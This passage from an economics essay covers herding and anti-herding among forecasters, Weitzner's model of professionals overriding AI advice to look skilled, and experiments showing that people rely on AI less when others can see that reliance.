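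Averaging the two shares protects the test from surprises that affect all forecasters. Pierdzioch and colleagues applied the test to forecasts of US housing starts, the number of new homes builders begin. Of 3,038 short-term forecasts below the consensus, 2,130 (70 per cent) were too low. Of 3,077 above it, 1,537 (50 per cent) were too high, so S, the average of the two shares, was 0.60. Forecasters had generally underestimated housing starts, which raised the first share and lowered the second, so the effect largely cancelled out in the average.

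### What the forecasting record shows

Bernhardt and colleagues used their test on analysts who forecast company earnings and found anti-herding, meaning that the analysts' forecasts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

German analysts behaved similarly. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, calculated an S of 0.583 for 77,279 earnings forecasts covering 1994 to 2005, and S was above 0.5 in every year. Honest forecasts would score 0.5, so this doesn't mean that analysts exaggerated 58 per cent of their forecasts. S was 0.56 for companies with up to 20 analysts and 0.61 for those with more than 45. This fits the idea of a contest in which a bigger crowd gives analysts more reason to stand out, but the evidence for that explanation is weak because Bernhardt and colleagues had found the opposite relationship in the United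 States.

The same pattern appears in forecasts of whole economies. For short-term forecasts of housing starts, Pierdzioch and colleagues obtained an S of 0.58 in Canada, 0.60 in the United States and 0.65 in Japan. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, tested 226,851 growth forecasts for 45 countries. They found significant anti-herding in 20 countries for the current year and in 31 for the following year. They found significant herding in nine countries for the current year and in five for the following year, mostly emerging economies such as Argentina, Peru and Turkey, as well as the Baltic states.

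Rülke and colleagues attribute the herding to crises rather than to low income, because S was not significantly related to a country's income per head. S averaged about 0.57 in normal times and fell by about 0.07 for each type of crisis, such as a banking collapse or a currency crash, that a country suffered in a given year. They suggest that forecasters herd in crises to protect their reputations, because those who are wrong together share the blame. The second manager in Scharfstein and Stein's model copies the first for the same reason.

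A low S can also have less strategic explanations. A large enough surprise alone pulls S towards 0.5, because nearly every forecast then misses on the same side. Among the German analysts' forecasts for 1998, for example, 86 per cent of those above the consensus proved too high but only about 18 per cent of those below it proved too low, and S fell to 0.52. This effect can't push S below 0.5, but slow updating can. Forecasters who react to bad news by moving only part of the way from last month's consensus will look as if they are herding, even if they are just cautious or behind with their work. Rülke and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause.

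Some research on stock analysts does find herding. Jegadeesh and Kim studied recommendations to buy or sell shares in *Do Analysts Herd?* (2010). Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer, and they infer that investors know analysts tend to herd. This evidence is indirect, since investors might also react less to a move towards the consensus because they already know the consensus. Still, recommendations resemble radiologists' reports more than earnings forecasts do, because they have only a few grades. Analysts may conform when they have to pick a category, even if they exaggerate when they can choose any number.

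*Do financial analysts herd?* is harder to reconcile with the other results because it also concerns earnings forecasts. In its model, adding forecasters narrows the spread of forecasts if they want to be close to one another and widens it if they want to be different. The paper uses a natural experiment and finds strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. This conclusion depends on the model accurately describing how analysts compete, whereas S requires much weaker assumptions. The finding is a reason to be less confident about anti-herding, but it doesn't outweigh the contrary results from several countries and types of forecast.

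### Random error can look like strategy

Currency forecasters appear to herd on one test and anti-herd on another. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank, examine monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, from as early as 1995 until 2024. About 77 per cent of the forecasters had an S above 0.5. A related test asks whether forecasters' errors depend on how far they stood from the consensus. By the paper's table of results, this test indicated anti-herding in about half of cases and herding in fewer than 2 per cent. (The accompanying text gives 31 and 18 per cent, which doesn't match the table.)

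Allayioti and Garratt also tested whether forecasters above the consensus later lowered their forecasts and those below it raised theirs. The results suggested herding in almost nine cases out of ten, but in fewer than half when the test used an older consensus, which forecasters were more likely to have seen by the time they made their forecasts.

Random error could produce both results. Suppose a forecaster who never looks at other people's numbers expects 2.5 when the consensus is 2.0, but publishes 2.9 on a passing hunch. That forecast is above the consensus and will probably prove too high, so the error test counts it as anti-herding. A month later the hunch has gone and the forecaster publishes 2.5, which the revision test counts as herding because it is closer to the consensus.

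Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, shows that the problem has other causes besides hunches and slips. Forecasters may use different models, hold different views about long-run growth, or misjudge how much weight their own information deserves. They may also deliberately publish a high number because guessing too low would be worse for them than guessing too high. All of these can look like herding or anti-herding, even though none involves paying attention to other forecasters. Shared mistakes distort S less because they tend to cancel in the average.

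In the running example, honest forecasts would differ from the public figure with a standard deviation of 0.29. To raise S from 0.50 to the 0.60 of the US housing forecasts, forecasters would have to add random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.26, almost as large as their real differences of opinion. That seems like a lot of noise for analysts who study one company's accounts in detail. It is quite believable for currency forecasters, since more than nine in ten of them did worse at horizons of up to six months than someone who predicted no change. Allayioti and Garratt themselves attribute most of the disagreement among forecasters to differing views, noise and individual error.

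Pierdzioch and colleagues found that the Canadian and US forecasters who anti-herded most were also the least accurate. This does not by itself show that strategic exaggeration reduces accuracy, because forecasters who made large random errors would also have a high S and poor accuracy, even if they had no strategy.

Clements found little evidence of herding or anti-herding in his own tests of US growth and inflation forecasts from 1981 to 2013. His data came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which doesn't disclose who made each forecast. Consensus Economics, which supplied the housing and growth forecasts, publishes forecasters' names. Forecasters are unlikely to win clients with bold predictions that nobody can trace to them, so the difference in results would make sense if the anti-herding found elsewhere were partly strategic. But the surveys also differ in other ways, so this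 is only suggestive. Overall, earnings analysts probably do exaggerate, but it is still unclear whether currency forecasters do.

### Who can afford to differ?

If people conform to protect their careers, those whose careers are least secure should conform most. Several studies of finance find this pattern. Naujoks and colleagues cite Hong, Kubik and Solomon, who found that inexperienced analysts herded more than experienced ones and suffered more for poor and bold forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Lamont, who found that older economic forecasters deviated more from the consensus, and Chevalier and Ellison, who found that older mutual fund managers invested more boldly. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that bold earnings forecasts were more common among analysts who had more experience, a better record or a larger employer.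 Yan's comparison of award-winning analysts with runners-up, described earlier, also suggests that people herd less once they have a good reputation.

Bold forecasts aren't necessarily exaggerated. An honest forecaster with better private information should forecast further from the public view. If the private signal in the example had a precision of 3 instead of 1, the honest forecast would be 3.0 instead of 2.5. Clement and Tse classify a forecast as bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. This measure can't distinguish a confident analyst who exaggerates from a skilled one who reports honestly. Older forecasters also don't represent everyone who started out with them. If firms dismiss young forecasters whose bold forecasts fail, the bold forecasters who remain will disproportionately be those whose forecasts succeeded.

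S can separate exaggeration from skill better than a count of bold forecasts can. Naujoks and colleagues found no relationship between S and either an analyst's experience or the size of their employer. But this is a fairly weak test of seniority. Their analysts had only 2.7 years of experience on average, partly because analysts who changed employer appeared in the data as new analysts. Analysts who covered more companies or industries were more likely to herd, perhaps because they had less time to form their own view of each.

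Prendergast and Stole's theory predicts that newcomers will act boldly and veterans cautiously, the reverse of the usual pattern. Able people have better information, so their decisions respond to it more strongly. A newcomer can therefore look able by acting boldly. Later in a career, a large change of mind would suggest that earlier decisions had rested on poor information, so veterans adjust too little.

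The two patterns may arise in different settings. In Prendergast and Stole's model, observers never learn what the right decision was, so they can't tell whether a bold newcomer was wrong. But they can soon check a forecast of earnings or growth against the actual figure. Ottaviani and Sørensen argue that when observers see the outcome, forecasters who don't yet know their own ability should be conservative, and those who know it well should exaggerate. Young forecasters would then be more cautious, as most of the finance studies found.

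Doctors and judges work both in settings where their decisions are later checked against the truth and in settings where they aren't. If a hospital routinely checks for missed lesions, a junior radiologist may have good reason to stay close to the AI. If nobody follows up the cases, the same radiologist might do better by visibly disagreeing with it. We can't tell from the finance evidence how often this happens, because outcomes in finance nearly always become known.

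### What carries over to AI advice

An AI's risk estimate can play the same role as the public forecast. If a doctor reports a risk estimate and expects colleagues to take it as what the doctor honestly believes, the reasoning behind the forecast of 2.125 also applies.

As in the earlier examples with only two answers, a better AI makes the problem worse. Shading removes part of the difference between the doctor's honest estimate and the AI's, and the share it removes equals the weight that the public estimate, here the AI's, deserves. If the AI and the doctor are equally precise, shading removes half of the difference. If the AI is three times as precise, shading removes three-quarters, and if it is nine times as precise, 90 per cent. A doctor whose honest estimate differs only slightly from a very good AI's would then report almost exactly what the AI said.

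The anti-herding results apply much less well to most other professionals. Forecasters are scored often, publicly and against rivals, and the only one to predict a boom can win clients from all the others. Most doctors and judges don't compete this way. A radiologist who catches a lesion that the AI missed may impress the head of department, but doesn't win a prize that depends on being the only one to catch it. This weakens the pressure to stand out but not the pressure to look well informed, so the forecasting results don't show that professionals will generally resist an AI's advice.

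Some professionals do compete in something like a contest. Specialists who sell second opinions have little to offer if they always agree with the AI, and the same is true of consultants whose clients can use the same system for much less money. Both groups may exaggerate their disagreements with the AI, as earnings analysts seem to do with the consensus, but there is little direct evidence on this yet.

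Vagueness may be more common than either shading or exaggeration, and harder to detect. A radiologist who writes that a lesion "cannot be excluded" conveys the direction of a suspicion but not its strength, as does a forecaster who says only "high". Radiologists also use such wording because they are uncertain or fear being sued. But a hospital that checked their reports only for bias would miss the information they had left out.

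Hospitals could still adapt the test for bias. Because a lesion is either present or absent, they would compare radiologists' probabilities with the percentage of patients who had lesions, instead of counting forecasts that proved too high. Suppose radiologists record their own probability of a lesion after seeing the AI's. If they are honest and well calibrated, about 40 per cent of the patients to whom the AI gave 20 per cent and the radiologist gave 40 will turn out to have a lesion. If 50 per cent did, that would suggest the radiologists had shaded their estimates towards the AI's, while 30 per cent would suggest they had exaggerated their disagreement. Clements's objection would apply here, because careless estimates would also look like exaggeration. The hospital would also have to find out what happened to every patient, including those it did not call back.

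## What changes when people know their own skill and the employer sees the AI's answer?

The radiologists in the earlier examples did not know how able they were. Most professionals have some idea, from exams, colleagues' comments and their patients' outcomes, and this knowledge can reverse the effect of career concerns. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, found that managers herd if they have no private knowledge of their ability and anti-herd if they have enough of it. Levy, in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, found that decision makers who care about their reputation contradict other people's recommendations too often, and that some decline to consult advisers even when advice is free.

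Levy (2000), in *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns*, derived excessive contradiction without the competition that exaggeration in forecasting contests depends on. Excessive contradiction could therefore also arise in an ordinary hospital department.

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, applied similar reasoning to AI. "Algorithm aversion" is the reluctance to use information from an algorithm, even when the information is good. Most explanations of it are psychological, but in Weitzner's model a rational worker overrides the AI to avoid looking replaceable.

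### Why efficient use of the AI breaks down

A worker has to say which of two equally likely outcomes is true. Half of workers are high-skill and half are low-skill. Each worker knows which they are, but the employer doesn't. Events then run as follows:

1. The worker receives a private signal and sees the AI's recommendation. The employer sees only the recommendation.
2. The worker reports an answer, which either follows the recommendation or overrides it.
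3. The truth comes out, and the employer revises its estimate of the chance that the worker is high-skill.

The worker cares only about the employer's estimate of their skill, because it determines future pay. High-skill workers are right more often than the AI and low-skill workers less often, and both groups' errors are independent of the AI's. Accuracy is highest when high-skill workers report their own signals and low-skill workers report the AI's answer, an arrangement Weitzner calls the first-best.

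The radiologists from the earlier copying example fit these assumptions. One group is 90 per cent accurate, the other is 60 per cent accurate, and the AI is 80 per cent accurate. The only change is that the radiologists now know which group they belong to.

Without an AI, honest reporting is an equilibrium. As before, a correct report brings a reputation of 60 per cent and a mistake brings 20 per cent. A less able radiologist therefore expects a reputation of 44 per cent from reporting honestly and 36 per cent from reporting the opposite, so even the less able do best by reporting honestly.

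An employer that can see the AI's answer can also judge radiologists by whether they followed it. Suppose the department achieved the first-best. Only able radiologists would ever override the AI, so an override would prove that a radiologist was able, even if it turned out to be wrong. A radiologist who followed the AI would have a reputation of 47 per cent if the AI was right and 9 per cent if it was wrong. Every radiologist would therefore want to override every recommendation, including those they agreed with, so the first-best could not be sustained.

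A situation where everyone reports their own reading would also be unstable. When less able radiologists disagree with the AI, they are right only 27 per cent of the time. If the employer expected everyone to report their own reading, these radiologists would expect a reputation of 31 per cent from overriding the AI and 49 per cent from following it, so they would follow it.

The equilibrium lies between these extremes. Able radiologists always report their own reading, while less able ones follow the AI in some disagreements and override it in others. Let H, L and A be the accuracies of high-skill workers, low-skill workers and the AI, and let f be the share of disagreements in which a low-skill worker follows. When a low-skill worker disagrees with the AI, the chance that the worker is right is

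q = L(1 − A) / [L(1 − A) + A(1 − L)].

The employer can see four combinations of choice and outcome, and each leads to a different reputation.

| Choice and outcome | Chance that the worker is high-skill | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode, right | R₁ = H / [H + (1 − f)L] | 73% |
| Overrode, wrong | R₂ = (1 − H) / [(1 − H) + (1 − f)(1 − L)] | 31% |
| Followed, right | R₃ = H / [H + L + f(1 − L)] | 54% |
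| Followed, wrong | R₄ = (1 − H) / [(1 − H) + (1 − L) + fL] | 13% |

These formulas also come from Bayes' rule. In the first row, for example, where the AI was wrong, high-skill workers had the right signal with probability H and always reported it. Low-skill workers had it with probability L and, when they did, reported it with probability 1 − f.

Low-skill workers will mix the two choices only if both give the same expected reputation, so f must satisfy

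qR₁ + (1 − q)R₂ = (1 − q)R₃ + qR₄.

The left side of the equation is the expected reputation from overriding, and the right side is the expected reputation from following. As f rises, overriding becomes a stronger sign of skill and following becomes a weaker one. Weitzner uses this to prove that exactly one value of f between 0 and 1 makes the two sides equal.

Real workers don't decide at random whether to override the AI, but Weitzner notes that the result would be essentially the same if low-skill workers had signals of varying strength and overrode the AI only when their signal was strong enough. That version seems more realistic, and it would probably do less damage, because workers would override the AI when they were most likely to be right.

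### A worker who makes the AI worse

In Weitzner's numerical example, low-skill workers are right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 60 per cent and high-skill workers 62 per cent. Low-skill workers follow the AI in only 1.5 per cent of disagreements. On average, workers who can see the AI's answer are right 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than the AI alone and almost the same as workers without it. Efficient use of the AI would raise their average to 61 per cent.

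Low-skill workers follow the AI so rarely here because overriding it puts their reputation at little risk. They still have a 45 per cent chance of being right when they disagree with it, and the two groups are so similar in skill that a mistake is only weak evidence of low skill.

Workers can do worse than the AI in this way only if their average accuracy without it is lower than the AI's. (The inequality in the July 2024 version of the paper is reversed, but the text and example are correct.) When workers do worse than the AI, the employer has reason either not to buy the AI or not to keep the worker. Overriding the AI to look indispensable can therefore harm the profession even when it helps each worker's career.

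### The same radiologists, now aware of their skill

Weitzner's equation also has a solution for the radiologists, in which the less able ones follow the AI in about 45 per cent of disagreements and override it in the rest. Either choice gives them an expected reputation of about 43 per cent. Able radiologists who disagree with the AI expect a reputation of 60 per cent if they override it and 26 per cent if they follow it, so they always report what they see.

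In this setting, following the AI does not protect a radiologist's reputation. The table shows that a radiologist who is wrong after overriding the AI ends up with a reputation of 31 per cent, while one who is wrong along with the AI ends up with 13 per cent. Defensive deference requires the opposite ordering. An override suggests confidence, and confidence is a sign of skill because people know how good they are.

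Suppose able and less able radiologists each read 500 scans. The able ones override the AI on 130 scans, correcting 90 of its mistakes and introducing 40 of their own. The less able ones override it on 122, correcting 33 mistakes and introducing 89. Overall accuracy is about 79.5 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the AI alone and 85 per cent if the department used the AI efficiently.

When the same radiologists didn't know their own skill, they copied the same AI in every disagreement and were right 80 per cent of the time. Knowing their own skill could have added five percentage points, because able radiologists would know when to trust themselves. But less able radiologists imitate their confidence, which cancels the whole gain. The department still learns something about who is able, which it couldn't when everyone copied the AI.

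The two patterns also harm different patients. Copying did harm when the AI cleared a scan but the radiologist suspected a lesion. If a missed lesion is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, less able radiologists are right to override the AI in that situation, because the chance of a lesion is still 27 per cent. Overriding does harm when they dismiss the AI's warning of a lesion. They do this in 61 of the 1,000 scans, and 44 of those patients have a lesion.

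As the AI improves, less able radiologists override it less often, because they are less likely to be right when they disagree with it. The next table changes only the AI.

| AI alone | Share of disagreements in which the less able follow | Radiologists with the AI | Efficient use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22% | 76.1% | 80% |
| 80% | 45% | 79.5% | 85% |
| 85% | 54% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

A better AI makes the department more accurate, but the department improves less than the AI does. Weitzner assumes that wages depend on how much workers add to the AI's accuracy, and suggests that less frequent overriding makes wages fall less as the AI improves than they would under efficient use. In this example, the radiologists' contribution instead falls more than it would under efficient use. When the AI's accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, their contribution falls from 6.1 points to slightly below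 zero, compared with a fall from 10 points to 5 under efficient use.

Concern for patients helps less here than it did with copying. Suppose radiologists also valued being right for its own sake, a fifth as much as they valued being thought certainly able rather than certainly not. The less able would then follow the AI in about 60 per cent of disagreements instead of 45. But when fewer people override the AI without good reason, an override becomes more impressive and therefore more tempting. The less able would always follow the AI only if being right were worth about 1.4 times as much to them as that difference in reputation.

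### How much self-knowledge does it take?

Nobody knows their own ability perfectly, so suppose instead that confidence is only a weak clue to skill. Half of the radiologists feel confident, and 60 per cent of them are able, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Confident radiologists are then right 78 per cent of the time, which is still below the AI's 80 per cent.

There is nevertheless an equilibrium in which confident radiologists override the AI whenever they disagree with it and the others always follow it. A confident radiologist who disagrees expects a reputation of 47 per cent from overriding and 46 per cent from following. If self-assessments were right less than about 59 per cent of the time, everyone would go back to copying the AI, so in this example fairly little self-knowledge is "enough" in Avery and Chevalier's sense. If self-assessments were right more than about 63 per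 cent of the time, even radiologists who lacked confidence would override some recommendations to look confident.

Shared mistakes increase herding in Scharfstein and Stein's model. *The impact of signal dependence and own ability awareness on herding behaviour* (Dassiou, 1999) added self-knowledge to that model, which reduces herding. In the earlier example, where able radiologists share some of the AI's errors, self-knowledge would lead the less able to follow the AI in about 72 per cent of disagreements instead of 45, and overall accuracy would rise to about 82 per cent. Being wrong alone would still be slightly better for a radiologist's reputation than being wrong with the AI, at 31 per cent against 26.

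The model also assumes that the employer knows less about the worker's skill than the worker does. Weitzner acknowledges that this rules out very frequent decisions, because the employer would soon learn how good the worker was, and gives the example of a treasury employee who forecasts a company's cash flow. Radiology fits less well, because radiologists read a great many scans and the head of department could learn how good they are from the same follow-up they learn from themselves. The gap in knowledge is probably widest for someone who has just changed jobs, or in a hospital that doesn't keep track of its radiologists' mistakes.

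### The department where everyone follows

Weitzner's model has other equilibria, including one in which every worker follows the AI regardless of skill. Everyone's reputation then stays at 50 per cent. If a radiologist in such a department overrode the AI, the employer might treat this as an honest reading by someone of unknown skill. An able radiologist's expected reputation would then be 48 per cent and a less able one's 31 per cent, so neither would gain from overriding.

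Weitzner excludes such equilibria by considering only those in which being right always improves a worker's reputation. That is reasonable for a paper about algorithm aversion, but the conformist department can't be dismissed as unrealistic. The conformist department is also slightly more accurate, at 80 per cent compared with 79.5. In Weitzner's example, the conformist workers would be right 60 per cent of the time instead of 58.5. An employer who cared only about average accuracy might therefore prefer conformity, but would learn nothing about which workers were able.

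Conformity depends on how the employer interprets an unexpected override and on how accurate the AI is. If the head of department reasoned that only an able radiologist would dare to contradict the AI, overriding it would become attractive and conformity would break down. If the AI were right less than 75 per cent of the time, able radiologists would gain by overriding it even if the employer gave them no credit for doing so.

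The contrast with the earlier result, in which radiologists who didn't know their own skill could only copy the AI, is therefore a little weaker than it first appears. Radiologists who do know their skill might either copy or override too often, and the theory doesn't settle which. Two hospitals with the same AI and equally skilled staff could develop opposite habits if one saw an override as a sign of confidence and the other saw it as a lapse.

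### When the AI is better than everyone

Weitzner assumes that high-skill workers are more accurate than the AI, but this is becoming harder to take for granted. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that a Microsoft system that questions patients and orders tests step by step was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual cases. The physicians could use textbooks and the internet. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네*, a Korean news report on the same research, gives the scores as 83 per cent for the AI and 36 per cent for the physicians. On cases from emergency admissions, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

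Specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as the first set, as 박 notes, citing the news site TechCrunch. The gap may be smaller in more routine work. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five AI models with 15 junior emergency doctors on 154 real patients from a Chinese hospital. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, got the main diagnosis right 90 per cent of the time, and the doctors 77.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and newer models are considerably stronger. These figures are averages, so some doctors may still beat the AI, but a theoretical model that requires half of all workers to beat it will fit fewer and fewer tasks.

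The argument for overriding holds without that assumption, as long as one group is more skilled than the other and so runs less risk in disagreeing with the AI. Suppose able radiologists are right 70 per cent of the time, less able ones 60 per cent and the AI 80 per cent. The equation still has a solution, in which the less able follow the AI in only about 11 per cent of disagreements. Able radiologists still prefer to report their own reading, which gives them an expected reputation of 50 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for following the AI, even though their overrides are wrong 63 per cent of the time.

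The damage is now much greater. If all the radiologists followed the AI, their accuracy would be 80 per cent, so conformity is now the efficient outcome as well as a possible one. Instead they achieve only about 66 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without any AI.

But an employer with such an AI might stop caring who reads scans best. If the right policy is to follow the AI every time, a radiologist who is right 70 per cent of the time is worth no more for reading scans than one who is right 60 per cent of the time. A reputation for independent skill would then bring no extra pay, and the motive for overriding would disappear. The motive would remain if the same skill were valuable elsewhere, such as in procedures the AI can't perform, or if employers were slow to notice how good the AI had become. Excessive overriding is therefore most likely to persist while employers still pay for judgment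 that is now worse than the AI's.

Weitzner cites two findings that fit the model but do not establish that people override AI for this reason. Shaffer and colleagues found that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations, but patients may simply dislike computers. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists were less likely to follow an AI they thought uncertain, which would be sensible even if nobody were watching. The field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* is a better test because it randomly varied whether evaluators could see how much workers relied on the AI.

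## Do workers rely on AI less when others can see it?

If workers override AI to look skilled, as Weitzner's theory predicts, they should rely on it less when an evaluator is watching. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, the economist David Almog found that workers did rely on it less, and that their accuracy fell as a result. It is less clear that they were trying to signal skill.

### The Upwork experiment

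In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, for a half-hour job paying $10. Each worker sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and truck. The worker chose a category for each photograph, then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

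A human resources (HR) specialist would then score each worker's anonymised results, and Almog would invite 30 per cent of the workers back to repeat the task for $20. The instructions said that the specialist would judge workers only on how accurate they were likely to be in another session with the same AI. Almog randomly assigned workers to three conditions, and told them what the specialist would know:

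- **Private:** the specialist saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct.
- **Public:** the specialist also saw how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.
- **Public with information:** the specialist saw the same two figures, and Almog had also assured the specialist that all the candidates had a strong record on Upwork.

The reassurance made no detectable difference, so Almog combined the two public groups. Workers in the private group switched to the AI's answer on 30.5 per cent of images, compared with 26.2 per cent in the public groups. Final accuracy was 79.1 per cent in the private group and 76.4 per cent in the public groups. Over 50 images, a worker whose reliance was visible made about two fewer switches and just over one more mistake.

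Workers in the public groups took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but those answers were not significantly more accurate. These workers were also no better at choosing which recommendations to reject. In the private group, every 100 switches added about 78 correct answers. Workers who rejected only the recommendations they had most reason to doubt would have lost far fewer than 78 correct answers for every 100 switches they gave up. Almog simulated cancelling 14 per cent of private workers' switches at random. Their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the public groups' gain of 20.3 points.

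Visibility explains only part of the workers' underuse of the AI. No worker was as accurate alone as the AI, and a worker who always followed it would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. The public groups fell 8.6 percentage points short of that and the private group 5.9, so roughly two-thirds of the public groups' shortfall remained even when nobody could see who had relied on the AI. Overconfidence is a likely cause of this remaining shortfall.

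### What the workers were afraid of

After the last image, the workers learned that they could choose one of three statements to appear in the public feedback on their Upwork profile. One praised their effort, one their skill at such tasks and one their confidence in their own judgment. In the private group, 57 per cent chose effort, 31 per cent skill and 12 per cent confidence.

Almog told the public groups that the feedback would also state whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. This raised the share choosing confidence to 26 per cent, while effort fell to 49 per cent and skill to about 25. If people choose the statement that best repairs the damage they expect, these workers feared that heavy reliance would make them look unsure of their own judgment. (The feedback never did mention AI reliance, because about 30 per cent of the workers asked Almog to leave it out.)

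The instructions encouraged this worry by reminding the public groups that heavy reliance might concern future employers. The reminder could explain their worry, but not why they focused on confidence rather than skill. A questionnaire without the same incentives produced similar results. Returning workers rated confidence the least important of the three traits to signal in general, but the most important in work involving AI.

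Workers' fear of a penalty was realistic, at least if evaluators thought as they did. Almog asked 93 returning workers from the public groups to score 20 other workers, showing them only each person's accuracy and reliance on the AI. Evaluators were more likely to be paired with workers they scored higher, and they earned 25 cents for each correct answer their partner gave in the next session. One more percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, while one more percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three extra switches lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

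This may be rational, because accuracy over 50 images is a noisy measure, with a standard error of about six percentage points, and an evaluator might reasonably look for other clues. Someone who seldom switched may have had better first answers, but may also be stubborn and reject good advice next time. When the AI is more accurate than every worker, stubbornness hurts accuracy, so it isn't clear that low reliance should count in a worker's favour.

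Almog's model shows how such a penalty could affect decisions. Workers keep their first answer only if their confidence in it exceeds

κ − λ,

where κ is the AI's accuracy and λ is the penalty they expect for each switch, measured in correct answers. Without a penalty, the threshold is 85 per cent. If workers expected the same penalty that they imposed on others, λ would be 0.36 and the threshold would fall to 49 per cent. They would then keep an answer that they thought had only an even chance of being right. If evaluators rewarded reliance instead, λ would be negative and the threshold would rise. With a reward of 0.10, workers would follow the AI unless they were more than 95 per cent sure that it was wrong and they were right.

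### The same effect without a job at stake

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, used the same task to test whether people care about being seen to rely on AI even when this cannot affect their income. The 220 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They could earn a $5 bonus for a correct final answer on one randomly chosen image, and had to join a short video call to find out whether they had won. Half knew that the researcher would also use the call to compare their reliance on the AI with the average participant's.

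The results were strikingly similar to those on Upwork.

| | Upwork, private | Upwork, public | Prolific, no review | Prolific, review on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched to the AI, when it disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

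Of the 110 participants who expected a review, 42 said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who didn't expect one. Embarrassment alone therefore seems enough to make people reject good advice, and career concerns may have added little on Upwork. But we can't calculate how much they added by subtracting one result from the other, because the Prolific participants had to face someone on camera, while the Upwork workers knew that the specialist would see only anonymised results.

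In the Prolific experiment, visibility reduced reliance on AI mainly among participants from ethnic minorities, and white participants showed no response. The comparison was exploratory and included fewer than 90 minority participants. The Upwork experiment had about twice as many people and showed no such difference, so the pattern may well have been due to chance.

### What observers think of people who use AI

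*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants in total. People expected others to think less of them for using AI at work, and observers did think less of AI users. In one of the experiments, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 1,215 participants read about employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

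The penalty was less uniform when participants chose whom to hire, knowing that their own pay would depend on the candidate's performance. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users were more likely to choose candidates who used it every day. In another experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was clearly suited to AI, such as writing personalised emails. Reif points out that the participants were giving first impressions of strangers, and that a colleague with an established reputation for hard work might be penalised less.

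Doctors judge one another in much the same way. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a physician who recommended a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The patient and the recommendation were always the same. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the physician had used generative AI to verify the decision, and 3.79 when AI had been the main decision-making tool. The score included a rating of how appropriate the recommendation was, so the clinicians may have thought less of the decision as well as the physician.

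The same clinicians rated generative AI as moderately useful for making accurate assessments. They didn't know how accurate this particular AI was or how the patient fared, and they took the survey in August and September 2024, so attitudes may have changed since. But patients seem to share some of their doubts. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 members of the public looked at advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never used it, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Younger participants reacted more strongly, so the penalty may not fade as younger patients replace older ones.

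*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave up some of their own resources to punish AI users. This behaviour looks more like enforcing a norm about effort than judging who is competent.

### How far this supports signalling of skill

Almog's experiments are good evidence that people rely on AI less because others can see it. They are weaker evidence that people do so to look skilled. Workers on Upwork were more worried about seeming to lack confidence. This fits Weitzner's model, where confidence is a sign of skill, but it would also fit a general dislike of looking dependent.

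The failed reassurance is only weak evidence against signalling. Workers should have had less to prove if the specialist already believed they were good, but Almog vouched for all the candidates equally, which gave the specialist no help in deciding which 30 per cent to rehire. Some workers also said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet these by using the AI less. An employer who has watched someone work for years knows much more about that individual, so we can infer little from the result about established working relationships.

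Visibility affected workers with more experience on Upwork about as much as those with less, even though an established reputation should make people worry less about how they look. But the specialist couldn't see these workers' reputations, so experienced workers had as much reason to worry as new ones.

The measure of reliance may also have created some of the effect. It counted only changed answers, so workers whose first answer matched the AI's appeared not to rely on it. Skilled workers would therefore have shown lower reliance even if they followed every recommendation, which makes low reliance a more natural sign of skill here than in other settings. Switching also meant visibly abandoning their first answer, which alone could look like a lack of confidence.

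Most professionals see the AI's recommendation before they commit to an answer, so they can follow it without publicly changing their mind. The Upwork results probably apply best to hospitals where radiologists record their own reading first.

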